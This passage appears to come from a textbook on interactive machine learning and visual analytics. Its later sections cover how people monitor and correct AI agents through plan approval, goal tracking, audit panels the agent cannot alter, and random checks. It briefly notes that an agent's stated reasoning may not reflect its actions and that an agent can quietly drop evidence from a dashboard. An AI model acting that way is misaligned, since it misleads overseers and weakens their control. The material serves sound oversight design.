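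An algorithm that selects only reports the classifier is unsure about would also miss the harbour reports that the classifier confidently gets wrong, so people should always label some randomly chosen reports.

### Editing features or rules

Sometimes the officer knows exactly what is wrong, for example that the word "forced" should count for more. Changing the word's weight can then save a lot of labelling, as it did for the people who sorted sports messages with EluciDebug. Other researchers have studied what happens when a correction does not change the model quite as people asked.

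Much of this work uses *topic models*, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents without labels. A topic is a ranked list of words, such as "flight, delayed, hours", and each document is a mixture of topics. In *The Human Touch*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2017) looked at how non-experts want to correct such models. No existing system supported all the corrections people asked for, so the researchers simulated the results.

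Alison Smith and her co-workers then built a system that actually carried out the corrections. *Closing the Loop* (2018) reports a study of it, and Smith, who later published as Renner, describes it more fully in her dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner 2020). Twelve people, nine of whom had no experience of topic models, worked on ten topics that the system had found in Twitter complaints to airlines. They could add a word to a topic, remove one, change the order of words, remove a document, merge topics, split a topic, or ban a word from all topics.

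To see why such a system may disobey, it helps to know what it recomputes. The model assigns every occurrence of a word to a topic. The probability of choosing topic *t* is proportional to

(uses of *t* in the document + α) × (uses of the word in *t* + β) ÷ (size of *t*)

where α and β are small starting values that act like extra uses. To remove a word from a topic, the program erases the word's assignments there and lowers its β almost to zero. It then runs the assignment process again, and the erased occurrences have to go somewhere, so the word may turn up in a topic that the user never touched.

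Reordering a topic's words is even less reliable. In Renner's example, one word has 10 uses in a topic and another has 6, and the user moves the second above the first. The program raises the second word's β from 0.01 to 4.01. Each word's uses plus β now total 10.01, so the next round of random assignments can rank either one higher.

The participants used the simple corrections to words most and generally found them the most useful. The exception was changing the order, which ten people tried but only two counted among the most useful. People noticed that the model did unexpected things, and their reactions ranged from positive to negative. Renner found no case of distrust, but some people perhaps trusted the system too much or had too little confidence in themselves. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it is a worrying possibility for a safety office, because an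 officer who blames themselves when the system ignores a correction will not report the fault.

In a larger follow-up in 2020, *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues measured these effects by randomly assigning people to one of three topic-modelling systems with the same interface. They analysed results from 95 participants. Two systems applied corrections by adjusting starting values, as in the 2018 study, and the third treated corrections as constraints on topic assignments. The researchers scored how fully each system carried out the corrections, with 1 meaning completely. The first two systems averaged 0.84 and 0.82. The third averaged 0.70 overall, but only 0.06 for changes to word order.

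People noticed this when they added or reordered words, and those using the third system also made fewer corrections and stopped sooner. They were worse at noticing when a new topic was incomplete. The third system kept only about half the words they had asked for, but they rated it no worse on this than the other systems.

Side effects were harder still to notice. In two of the systems, each correction replaced about 12% of the top 20 words in topics the user had not touched, or two to three words per topic, compared with 3% in the third system. Yet people's ratings of unexpected changes did not differ significantly between the systems. Some enjoyed the side effects because an unrequested word could be interesting. Another person, who had removed a word and then found it in a different topic, called it "bad ml!" (machine learning). The most common complaint was about speed, as updates took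 15 to 20 seconds on average. When updates take this long, users should at least be able to stop one they no longer want.

Of the 95 people, 98% thought they had improved the model, but only 42% had improved it as measured by coherence, a standard measure of topic quality. Coherence measures whether the top words of a topic tend to occur together in other texts, in this case Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a poor reference for complaints on Twitter, and someone may reasonably accept one messy topic in return for two that suit their purpose. The coherence result therefore does not prove that people damaged their models. Their own opinions do not prove that they improved them either, because people who have just spent half an hour on a model are not neutral judges of it.

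Results from simulated users also don't always hold for real people. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, by Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, had earlier tested the same three approaches with simulated corrections and found that adjusted starting values gave users better control, while constraints gave better topics. With real people, adjusted starting values still gave better control, but constraints gave slightly less coherent topics than the better of the other two approaches. *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation*, by Schofield, Wu and colleagues, reports that practitioners still find topic models slow and challenging after two decades of progress in language processing.

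### Semantic interaction

Semantic interaction helps when the officer can see that two reports belong together but cannot say which words or settings would group them. The officer moves the reports on a map, and the system works out new feature weights from the move.

Most systems of this kind use a weighted distance. If report *x* has the value *x*ₖ on feature *k*, and report *y* has the value *y*ₖ, the squared distance between them is

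D(x, y) = Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

where *w*ₖ is the weight of feature *k*. A feature with a large weight pushes reports that differ on it far apart, and a feature with a weight of zero has no effect.

In an invented example, three reports each have two features, the incident's severity and the number of people involved. Report A is (2, 1), B is (2, 5) and C is (6, 1). Both features start with a weight of 0.5.

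- D(A, B) = 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 4² = 8
- D(A, C) = 0.5 × 4² + 0.5 × 0² = 8
- D(B, C) = 0.5 × 4² + 0.5 × 4² = 16

If the map draws these numbers as distances, the reports lie on a line with A halfway between B and C. The officer thinks A is much more like B and drags it four-fifths of the way there. This reduces A's distance from B from 8 to 1.6 and increases its distance from C from 8 to 14.4. The system then calculates weights that reproduce these distances. A and B differ only in the number of people, so their distance is 16*w*₂, and the weight for people is 0.1. A and C differ only in severity, so their distance is 16*w*₁, and the weight for severity is 0.9. The distance between B and C, which the officer did not change, is still 16.

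The officer has told the system that severity matters more, without mentioning severity. But this works only because no other feature could explain the move. Suppose the reports have a third feature, hours the machine was out of service, with the same values as severity (2 for A and B, and 6 for C). Many sets of weights would then reproduce the move equally well. The table shows three of them and what each implies for a new report, D, about a minor fault that involved one person but stopped a hoist for six hours.

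| Weights (severity, people, hours) | A to B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 7.2 |

D is in the same place as A with the first set, but as far from A as C is with the second. The officer's move isn't enough to determine which set is right, and more computing power wouldn't help. The three reports that the officer moved look the same in every case, so the officer can't detect the problem from a map of those reports. The system should therefore show the weights it has inferred and let the officer change them. It could also show report D and ask where it belongs, because placing a report on which the two features differ can help determine which weights are right.

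Another ambiguity comes from the reports that the user doesn't move. Building on earlier work, *Interactive dimensionality reduction using similarity projections* (2018) notes that people often move points relative to others that stay in place, without telling the system which ones they mean. An officer who drags report A towards report B also moves it closer to the reports around B.

#### Dis-Function

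*Dis-Function* (Brown, Liu and colleagues, 2012) uses this distance and partly addresses both ambiguities. The user shows which points a move concerns by marking two sets, one in red and one in blue, and then moves the sets closer together or further apart. A bar chart shows the current weight of every feature, and a table keeps the weights from earlier rounds. The user can also undo a move with a button.

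To update the weights, the program compares the distance between each red and blue point after the move with the distance before it. The ratio is below 1 if the user has moved them closer and above 1 if the user has moved them apart. For all other pairs it is 1. The program then looks for weights that make the following sum, taken over all pairs of points, as small as possible:

Σ *L* × (new distance − ratio × old distance)²

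The factor *L* is larger for the pairs that the user moved, which would otherwise hardly affect the result. A set of 178 points has 15,753 pairs, and someone who marks five red and five blue points changes only 25 of them. Since the other pairs should keep their old distances, the formula also preserves some of what the user taught the system in earlier rounds.

Brown and colleagues tested Dis-Function with ten people and a standard dataset of 178 wines from three classes. They added ten features of random numbers to the 13 real ones. None of the participants were wine experts, so the researchers coloured each point by its correct class and told people to bring points of the same colour together. After four to twelve rounds, all ten participants were satisfied with the map and had produced low weights for the random features. The accuracy of a simple classifier that copies the class of the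 nearest wines also rose, from about 90% to between 92% and 98%.

The low weights are good evidence that the method can find irrelevant features, because the researchers knew in advance which features were irrelevant. The accuracy figures are less convincing, because they come from the same wines that people had moved while they could see the correct classes. They do not show how well the weights would work on new wines, or with experts who must rely on their own judgement.

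Participants found that moving just a few points barely changed the weights. Pulling points together worked better than pushing them apart, because two points can approach each other in only one direction but can separate in many. An update took about a second for the wines, but the time grows with the square of the number of points, so 10,000 reports would take over 3,000 times as long. The safety office would therefore have to let the officer arrange a sample of a few hundred.

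#### ForceSPIRE and whether to show the weights

ForceSPIRE, a prototype by Endert and colleagues, treats two documents as similar when an analyst moves them together. It also gives more weight to words that the analyst highlights, writes in a note or searches for. The documents then move gradually to their new positions, so the analyst can watch what changes.

Endert and colleagues are less keen than Brown's group on showing the weights. A separate window in ForceSPIRE lists them, but a user study suggested that people may neither want nor need it. Weights also become less meaningful as features grow more numerous and more abstract. This problem is worse in a system like *DeepVA* (2020), which applies a weighted distance to features that a program extracts from images, because an analyst could not interpret a bar labelled "feature 212". Endert and colleagues suggest colouring the words in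 each document by their weight, so that analysts can see what the system has learned as they read.

If the office plans to use the weights to sort reports that nobody has moved, an officer has to check the weights. The example with report D shows that a map can look correct even when the weights are wrong. If there are thousands of features, listing the ten weights that changed most is enough. If the features have no names, the system can show the reports or images that moved furthest without the user touching them.

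A system can also learn how to measure similarity from labels. *FDive* (2019) uses the user's labels to choose a similarity measure and train a model of which items are relevant. This suits an officer who can say that a report is relevant but has no opinion on how similar it should be to the others.

### Steering a language model

A language model has no list of word weights that an officer could edit, and retraining one is expensive, so the office would normally correct the model by changing its instructions. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents a workspace for this. The user writes instructions for a language model to extract or classify something in each document of a collection, then inspects the results alongside the documents and attaches notes to any that are wrong. The system uses a language model to propose better instructions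 based on the notes, and the user decides whether to adopt them. If a task seems too complex for the model, the system suggests dividing it into smaller steps.

In the safety office, the officer might attach the note "not an equipment failure" to a report about the filing cabinet that somebody forced open. The system could turn this into an instruction to ignore office furniture, or to ignore anything that staff opened by force. Both fit the note, but the second would also exclude the gate. The third feature was ambiguous in the same way, and the remedy is the same. The officer should read the proposed instruction before accepting it, which is easier than reading a bar chart of weights, and then try it on other reports.

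The evidence on DocWrangler comes from ten people who thought aloud while using it and from more than 1,500 recorded interactions with a public version. Some users turned open-ended questions into classification tasks because the answers were easier to check. Others started with vague instructions to find out what the documents contained or what the model could do. These observations show how people work with such a system, but not that the notes made the results more accurate.

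### How feedback can make a model worse

All these controls are meant to let the user add knowledge that the model lacks. But users usually decide what to correct by looking at a display of the training data. If they see a chance pattern there and confirm it, the model counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose the word "Tuesday" occurs in 12 of the office's 800 training reports and has nothing to do with failures. A quarter of the reports describe failures, so on average three of the 12 would. By chance, six do, as would happen for about one in 20 unrelated words that occur in 12 reports. "Tuesday" now occurs in 3% of the 200 failures and 1% of the 600 harmless reports, so the naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds of a failure by 3. If a report contains "Tuesday" and no other informative word, its estimated probability of describing a failure rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

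The officer sees a long bar for "Tuesday", remembers that some machines are serviced on Mondays, and decides the pattern makes sense. They double the word's importance, so the program applies its ratio twice. The odds rise to 1/3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 0.75, but the correct probability is still 0.25. On the training data, the change will probably look like an improvement because it raises the scores of the six failures that contain the word.

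This is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model matches chance features of its training data and does worse on new data. There is the same risk with maps, where an officer who drags reports together because they already look like a cluster may be reinforcing a distortion introduced by the projection.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Their system uses a simple model of the user as someone who rationally combines what they already know with what the display shows. From the user's answer, the system estimates what the user knew beforehand and uses only that. In a much simplified version for "Tuesday", if the display shows a ratio of 3 and the officer also says 3, the officer's own contribution is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, which changes nothing. If the officer says 6, the contribution is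 6 ÷ 3 = 2.

In a test of the method with 48 people, a linear model predicted the sentiment of a text from its words, and the participants rated how relevant individual words were. Predictions were better when the system corrected this feedback for what the participants had seen than when it used the feedback unchanged.

This supports the idea for one task and one simple type of model. The method also depends on its assumption about how people reason. If an officer knew from years of experience that the right ratio was 3 and ignored the display, the method would not count that knowledge. The office can reduce the problem more simply by asking officers which words matter before they see the chart. Their answers then cannot come from the chart, though they may still come from having read the same 800 reports.

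### Preview, undo and a test on unseen data

A preview applies a correction to a copy of the model and shows what would change. Suppose the officer wants to give "forced" more weight to catch reports about gates. The preview shows that 35 more reports would rise above the reading threshold, 20 of them about lockers, filing cabinets and a vending machine (these numbers are invented). Accepting the change would add an hour of unnecessary reading, so the officer looks for a narrower correction, such as a rule that applies only when "forced" and "gate" occur together. The preview should list the largest changes among reports the user has not touched, because participants in the 2020 topic-model study did not reliably notice side effects.

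Undo lets people try a correction before they are sure of it. In the 2018 study, participants could undo a correction only before saving it, because the system could not restore an earlier model. In the 2020 version, they could also undo saved corrections, and 36 of the 95 participants did so, 58 times in total. They most often reversed topic deletions and splits. These are large changes whose results are hard to foresee, so they most need a preview.

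To support undo, the system has to save the model as it was before each correction, because reversing the correction may not restore it. In a topic model that assigns words partly at random, for example, adding a removed word back can produce a different topic. Each saved version should include the labels, weights and instructions that belong together. Undo restores only the model, so if the office has already put a hoist back into service because of a wrong score, someone still has to take it out.

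Neither safeguard can detect the mistake with "Tuesday". A preview would show some reports with higher scores, which is what the officer wanted, so the officer would seem to have no reason to undo the change. Only the checked reports that the office has set aside for testing can reveal the mistake. The office should draw these reports at random and keep them off every display that officers use for making corrections. Reports that a person or an algorithm picked for labelling are unsuitable because they are not typical of the rest.

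Suppose the office compares the old and new versions on 200 such reports and finds that the corrections fixed 18 errors and introduced 6. If the corrections made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably better overall. The officer should still read the six reports with new errors, in case those errors are more serious than the ones that were fixed.

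## Supervising computations and AI agents while they work

Users usually correct a model after seeing its results. But some computations take hours, and an AI agent may take dozens of steps, some with effects outside the computer, before it presents anything. Someone who only looks at the end may find a mistake they could have corrected in the first minute, or an irreversible action.

### Four forms of involvement

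Mühlbacher (2018), in *Human-Oriented Statistical Modeling*, reprints a 2014 paper on how people can take part in a computation while it is running. He and his co-authors distinguish four forms of involvement:

- *Feedback on execution* tells the user whether the program is still working and how far it has got.
- *Feedback on results* gives the user a preliminary answer and shows which data and settings produced it.
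- *Control of execution* lets the user cancel the work or change its order.
- *Control of results* lets the user change the answer through the data or parameters. This control is *inner* if the change takes effect during the run and *outer* if the computation has to start again.

Many programs offer only a progress bar and a cancel button while they run. Suppose the safety office has a program that compares every pair of its 10,000 reports and sorts them into eight groups, which takes, say, an hour. With only a progress bar, the officer can't tell whether to cancel the run. If a preliminary grouping appears after ten seconds, the officer may see that the program has separated the reports by depot because each depot's staff use their own stock phrases. The officer can then cancel, remove the phrases and start again within seconds instead of after an hour.

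### Partial results and when to trust them

*Progressive visual analytics* means showing usable partial results while a computation is still running. Many algorithms return only a final answer, so developers have to find a way to get partial results from them. Mühlbacher describes four ways to do this.

The most widely applicable method is to run the algorithm on part of the data first, because the developer needs to know very little about how it works. For example, a program that compares every pair of reports takes time proportional to the square of their number. If a full run on 10,000 reports takes an hour, a run on 500 takes 9 seconds and a run on 2,000 takes 2.4 minutes. These two extra runs add about 4% to the total time. If the time grew in direct proportion to the number of reports, the first result would take three minutes and the extra runs would add 25%.

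A developer can also run a simplified version of the algorithm first, such as one that searches approximately. This requires knowing what each setting does, and it fails if the simplified version's results predict the full version's poorly, as can happen with statistical models whose settings control how closely they fit the data.

Some work divides into independent parts, such as one for each depot. The program can process these separately and combine whatever is ready, without repeating any work. The user can cancel between parts but should not change the settings halfway, because the results for different depots would then not be comparable.

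An iterative algorithm improves its answer in rounds, each starting from the previous answer, so the program can show the answer after every round. The user can then usefully intervene during the run, for instance to move the algorithm away from a poor solution it is about to settle on. This requires the program to output its complete state after one round and start the next from it.

Users who see partial results may stop too soon. Suppose a program has processed 400 randomly chosen reports and classed 80 of them as equipment failures. The best estimate for the whole pile is 20%, but the program's final figure could easily be anywhere from 16% to 24%. Halving that range takes four times as many reports. If a bar chart updates as the program runs but doesn't show the range, it will look just as definite after 400 reports as after 10,000.

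Repeatedly testing partial results makes a false conclusion more likely. Suppose two depots have the same underlying failure rate. An officer who waits for the full count and applies the usual 5% significance test has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rates differ. If the officer instead applies the test at ten evenly spaced points during the count and stops as soon as one result is significant, the chance rises to about 19%, even though each test is valid by itself.

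Mühlbacher notes that the way a developer chooses the subsets strongly affects how representative the early results are. If the program takes the reports by date, the first tenth may contain none of the new tick-box forms, and the range around the estimate would then be narrow and misleading. An iterative algorithm has no such range, because its successive answers are not random samples. The display can show how much the grouping changed over the last few rounds, but a grouping that has barely changed for ten rounds may still change later.

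The office should therefore process reports in random order and decide in advance how precise a result it needs. An officer who has to act sooner can let the program finish in the background and be alerted if the final result contradicts the early one. A partial result would justify sending a mechanic, but not putting a hoist back into service.

Mühlbacher's work shows how to make partial results available and surveys which common algorithms in the statistics environment R allow it. A technical analysis cannot show whether people make better decisions with such results.

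### The same four forms for AI agents

The four forms apply to agents with some changes.

| Form | A long computation | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on execution | Time elapsed, share of the data processed | Current step of the plan, subgoals achieved |
| Feedback on results | A partial chart or grouping | Drafts, extracted data, code and sources |
| Control of execution | Cancelling, or changing the order of work | Approving, pausing or stopping a step |
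| Control of results | Changing the data or parameters | Editing the plan, doing a step by hand, going back to an earlier state |

An agent's work is most like an iterative algorithm, because each step builds on the one before. Correcting an agent partway through is therefore worthwhile, and an early mistake affects everything after it. But progress is harder to measure, because an agent that has finished four of six steps may revise its plan and then have finished four of eleven. Cancelling a computation such as a grouping leaves nothing behind, but stopping an agent halfway may leave a hoist out of service with no mechanic booked.

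Suppose the officer asks an agent to find machines at the harbour depot that had repeated faults in March and book inspections for the urgent ones. Two recent systems are examples of how the officer might follow and correct this work.

#### Showing the plan

*HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which several agents operate ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data, for a user. A lead agent turns the user's request into a list of steps and assigns each to a specialised agent, such as one that writes code or one that searches the web. The user can reorder, add, remove or rewrite steps, and nothing runs until they approve the plan.

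In the safety office, the first step of the agent's plan might be "collect the text of all harbour reports from March". The officer knows that these reports contain hardly any text and adds "and the ticked boxes". This correction takes a few seconds, while finding the omission in a finished list of inspections could take hours. However, a plan only describes what the agent is supposed to do, and a later step such as "rank the machines by urgency" may hide the most important decision in the task.

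#### Tracking subgoals

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) separates goals from tasks. A goal is a state the user wants, such as having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. Tasks are the actions that might achieve it, such as searching for flights and applying a coupon. OrchVis turns a request into a hierarchy of goals, which the user checks and edits before the agents begin. While the agents work, it shows progress towards each goal and hides the tasks unless the user asks to see them.

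To measure progress, OrchVis attaches conditions to each goal that a program can check. Hard conditions must hold, while soft ones are preferences. It then calculates a score:

(share of hard conditions met) + λ × (share of soft conditions met)

The number λ sets how much preferences count. Suppose an inspection has four hard conditions, one of which is that the mechanic is certified, and two preferences about timing. With λ at 0.5, a booking that meets every hard condition and neither preference scores 1.0. A booking that meets both preferences and every hard condition except certification scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Ranking by this score would put the unacceptable booking first. OrchVis also reports whether each subgoal has been achieved, and a display should show that status first and use the score only to compare acceptable options.

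A goal can also pass its check when the agent has made a mistake. If the agent wrongly decides that only one machine is urgent and books an inspection for it, the goal "Inspection booked for every urgent machine" will pass. The officer would see a completed goal, and the mistake would be in the tasks that OrchVis hides.

#### Exposing data and code

At every step, HiLSVA records the planned action, the action carried out, the state of the software and the resulting image. It also lets users review the code the agents write. This helps people who can read code, but many safety officers cannot.

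Beside each step, the display could show how many records went in and how many came out, with a link to the removed records. Suppose the harbour depot filed 122 reports in March and the agent's code drops every report of fewer than five words as incomplete. If the display shows "122 in, 31 out" (invented numbers), the officer can see that something is wrong without knowing how to program. An agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so the officer also needs the software that carries out those actions to record them and their sources.

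#### Flagging conflicts

Two subgoals can each succeed and still be incompatible. In Zhou's example, agents plan a trip to San Francisco, and the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. OrchVis highlights the two goals and opens a panel showing the goals above the agents' tasks. It suggests repairs, each with its predicted effect on progress, risk and cost. The user chooses one or asks for a new plan. Meanwhile, only the affected parts of the work stop.

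The safety office would have a similar conflict if one agent booked a hoist inspection for Thursday morning and another scheduled a delivery that needed the same hoist. A program can detect this conflict if both bookings name the hoist. If the delivery is recorded only as "harbour, heavy goods", the program misses the conflict, and the officer may wrongly assume there is none. Incomplete records also make it risky to pause only some of the work, because an agent writing the monthly safety summary could keep using a list of faults that another agent is still correcting.

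#### Asking for approval

HiLSVA asks for approval before critical or irreversible actions, including running code that an agent has written. In one demonstration, a user wants to find vortices in the flow around a half-cylinder. The agent writes a script to compute a standard measure of rotation and asks before running it. Approval is useful here only if the user can judge the script. Ai and colleagues left the vortex task out of their user study because they thought novices might not reliably understand the measure.

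An approval request should describe something the person can assess. Instead of asking "Run script 14?", it should name the hoist, link to the three reports behind the proposal, state that Friday's delivery would have no hoist, and explain how to reverse the decision. An officer who receives 40 requests a day may start to approve them unread, so the office should reserve them for actions that somebody would sometimes refuse.

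#### Pausing and reversing

HiLSVA users can take over ParaView at any time, make a change by hand and give control back to the agents. This helps when a correction is easier to make than to describe. In a demonstration with a foot scan, the user improves the picture of the toe bones by adjusting the display directly, because describing the change in words would have required exact values.

Users can also return to an earlier step. In another demonstration, the agents draw the air currents in a simulated tornado with three different settings. The user prefers the second version, restores it and all its settings with one click, and continues from there. The agents work inside isolated software containers, so a failed experiment in one session does not affect other sessions.

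None of this undoes actions outside the program, so the office could have the agent finish all the reading, counting and drafting before it takes any of those actions. The officer can then go back as often as necessary before anyone at the depot receives an instruction.

### What the evaluations measured

People may also need help supervising work that is already finished, when there is too much of it to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents displays for overseeing FARS, an automated system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. FARS started on 12 February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in over 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. AIMC covers the first 103. An automated reviewing service had scored and criticised each paper, and AIMC charts the scores, common weaknesses and changes in topic. It also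 plots each paper's novelty against its review score to help people choose which to read.

| | OrchVis | HiLSVA | AIMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Goals, progress and conflicts, with the agents' tasks on request | The plan, the current step, the live display, code and a record of earlier steps | Charts of scores, weaknesses, topics and novelty in finished papers |
| What the person can change | Goals before the start, then repairs and plans when goals conflict | The plan, the level of autonomy and the display itself, with a return to earlier steps | Which papers to read, but nothing in the agents' work |
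| Evaluation | No user study | 12 people using three levels of autonomy, with no comparison without HiLSVA | One case study of 103 papers, with no formal evaluation by experts |

OrchVis is therefore a design proposal. Zhou plans user studies, but there is no evidence yet that people who use OrchVis notice more problems or make better decisions.

HiLSVA has the most evidence, from a study of 12 people: three experts in scientific visualisation, four scientists with little experience of such tools and five novices. Each did three tasks, one in each of three modes. In the fully autonomous mode, the agents worked with minimal intervention, while in the half-autonomous mode, people could guide them. In the mixed-initiative mode, the system also asked for feedback and reused what it had learned from earlier work. The average times in the three modes were 9.83, 11.67 and 13.50 minutes, respectively.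 The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), so they could be due to chance, though it would be unsurprising if more involvement took more time.

In the study by Ai and colleagues, every participant completed every task in every mode, so the results do not support their claim that mixed-initiative interaction improved task completion. Participants also answered 12 questions about what the finished displays showed, and nobody got more than one wrong, so more involvement could hardly have improved the results. The agents' work contained no planted mistakes, so the study can't show whether participants would have caught one.

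The participants' preferences are more informative. All 12 gave the highest possible rating to being able to revisit earlier steps. Yet when they could choose a mode for the last task, seven chose full autonomy, two the half-autonomous mode and three the mixed one. They seem to have wanted to be able to intervene without having to do so all the time. That preference makes sense for a display that a user can check at a glance and redo in minutes, but less so for a list of hoists, where a user can't tell whether a missing hoist is safe or was left out by mistake.

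AIMC provides feedback on results but no control. Its map uses a measure of novelty that Pal and Mueller calculate from how rarely a paper's keywords occur in the collection. Each keyword scores 1 divided by the number of times it occurs, and the paper's score is the average. For example, a hypothetical paper with one unique keyword and two that occur 20 times each scores (1 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.37, while a paper with three keywords that each occur four times scores 0.25. One odd or misspelt keyword can therefore make an ordinary paper look more novel than one on a consistently uncommon subject.

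The other axis of the map, labelled "impact", is the automated review score. About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5.0 and 6.0, so small errors in the scores could change the reading order considerably. AIMC also finds that low-scoring papers more often have weak comparisons with other methods and too little statistical testing. Because the criticisms and the scores come from the same automated reviewer, this finding may show only what that reviewer penalizes. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and the reviews may compound, and they present the displays as a way to direct expert attention, not as a judgement of the science. They could test whether the displays direct attention well by having experts read some high-ranked papers and some random ones without knowing which are which.

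### When the agent designs the display

In all three systems, people designed the main displays in advance. *Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) proposes leaving part of that work to an agent. An *agentic dashboard* is a lasting workspace in which the agent chooses the analytical methods, the charts and the links between them as the user's questions change.

The designer writes down what the agent may decide instead of specifying each chart. The first part of this specification gives the purpose of the analysis and its intended users. The second describes the data, the kinds of output and how users can interact with them. The last sets limits on the agent and the checks that its results must pass. Lee and colleagues recommend enforcing essential limits with ordinary program code, because an agent may misinterpret written instructions. Important changes should be visible and reversible,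 and some should need approval.

An example using a city's air-quality data illustrates the idea. An expert asks how July was different, and the agent produces a chart of daily values, a map of the measuring stations and a chart of air quality by wind direction. The expert then selects the stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent enlarges the map, separates the selected stations from the others in the daily chart and adds a comparison of pollutants in which nitrogen dioxide stands out. It also proposes removing the wind chart as less relevant, and the expert agrees.

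This way of working is convenient, and every chart in the example keeps a record of its data and methods. But the agent also chooses which evidence the expert sees when checking its analysis. Wind direction could partly explain high pollution near a highway. Once the wind chart is removed, the remaining charts all suggest traffic as the cause. The expert approved the removal, but could judge the chart's relevance only from what the analysis had found by then.

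Lee and colleagues recognise that an agent may misunderstand a question, choose an unsuitable method or change the workspace without the user noticing, and that a flawed analysis can still look correct. They therefore argue that evaluations should follow a dashboard through a series of changes and test whether experts can detect and reverse a mistake. They have not done such an evaluation or any user study, and their air-quality example is only an illustration.

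The agent may also be a poor judge of its own charts. Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 papers in *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* and warn that language models are weak at understanding space, time and relationships in displays. The research they cite for this is from 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, checking the underlying numbers is safer than asking the agent whether its chart looks right.

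For the safety office, the best protection would be a small on-screen panel that the agent cannot change. It could show the number of reports by depot and form, how many the analysis left out, every outside action the agent has taken and a few randomly chosen reports. A separate program should produce the panel directly from the database. If the agent draws a chart of failures by depot that leaves out the tick-box forms, the panel will still show that 91 of the harbour's 122 reports were left out.

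The office also doesn't need an agentic dashboard for its weekly sorting of reports. Lee and colleagues recommend conventional systems for recurring analyses like this one, which have stable requirements and must be highly reliable. They expect agentic dashboards to be most useful for analyses that nobody can plan completely, such as finding out why the harbour's figures collapsed.

### How much a person can watch

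Most of what researchers know about agents in visual analytics comes from systems that did little on their own. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 systems containing 207 human and software agents and found that the software agents had low autonomy, so a person could usually keep up with them. Someone who supervises several agents for hours has to choose which parts of their work to leave unchecked.

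Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied this problem over periods of a minute or two. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched an agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the running record of an agent's reasoning hard to follow. A participant without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said, "I basically trust it." Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while an agent ran, but they had to keep both jobs in mind because the agent might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

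The researchers then built Sidecar, an assistant that appears beside the main agent's chat. It uses a separate language model to read the agent's work as it happens. It suggests ideas to explore and lists decisions the agent has made without being told to, such as which formula to use to calculate the amount of food for a party. Users can ask it questions, but it cannot change the main agent's work.

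Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The researchers recorded 119 waits, whose median length was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 seconds without.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
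| Fragmented attention (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Involvement in the agent's work (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Sidecar kept people on the task, and six said it helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But it doubled the median rating for mental demand. People had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. One described being caught in a loop because new suggestions appeared while they were still thinking about the last one. A designer without coding experience received questions about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

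The study shows that a summary can hold people's attention for a single session, but it is weaker evidence about supervision. People can spend time on the right tab without finding mistakes, and the researchers did not measure how many mistakes participants missed. Participants worked on assigned tasks with no real consequences, and five cited novelty as a reason for their engagement. Many also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they would probably have missed any bad decision that Sidecar left out.

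All summaries carry this risk, but people still need them. Some experts who tried HiLSVA complained that it produced too much information without highlighting what mattered. Ai and colleagues responded by hiding the agents' intermediate reasoning and tool use and showing short results instead. This makes the system easier to read but removes some of the details that could reveal a mistake. A better compromise would be to show the short version by default and keep every detail one click away.

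Ranking has a similar weakness. Suppose the safety office's agents complete 200 tasks a week, ten of which contain a serious error, and the officer has time to check 25 (all numbers are invented). If the officer checks the 20 tasks that a program ranks as most suspicious and finds six of the errors, four remain among the other 180. As with reports below the reading threshold, the officer can use the remaining five checks on tasks chosen at random from those 180. This has only about an 11% chance of finding any of the four errors in a given week, but if the pattern continues, the chance of finding at least one over ten weeks is about 68%. The officer can learn from an error found this way what kind of problem the ranking misses.

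The office can also protect the officer's attention by controlling when agents interrupt. Stähle and colleagues suggest letting people tell software agents when they are available, to reduce the mental effort of working with the agents. An agent could hold its questions about duplicate reports until two o'clock but interrupt at once about a cracked hook. The office also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The agent can leave a duplicate report as it is and continue, but a hoist with a cracked hook should stay out of service until a person replies.

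## Reducing the user's errors of judgement

Even with good displays and controls, a user can follow the system when it is wrong, or see a pattern in the data that is not there. Users who tend to follow wrong outputs need an easier way to check them, while those who see false patterns have usually looked at a large number of charts and need a stricter standard of evidence.

### When to follow the system

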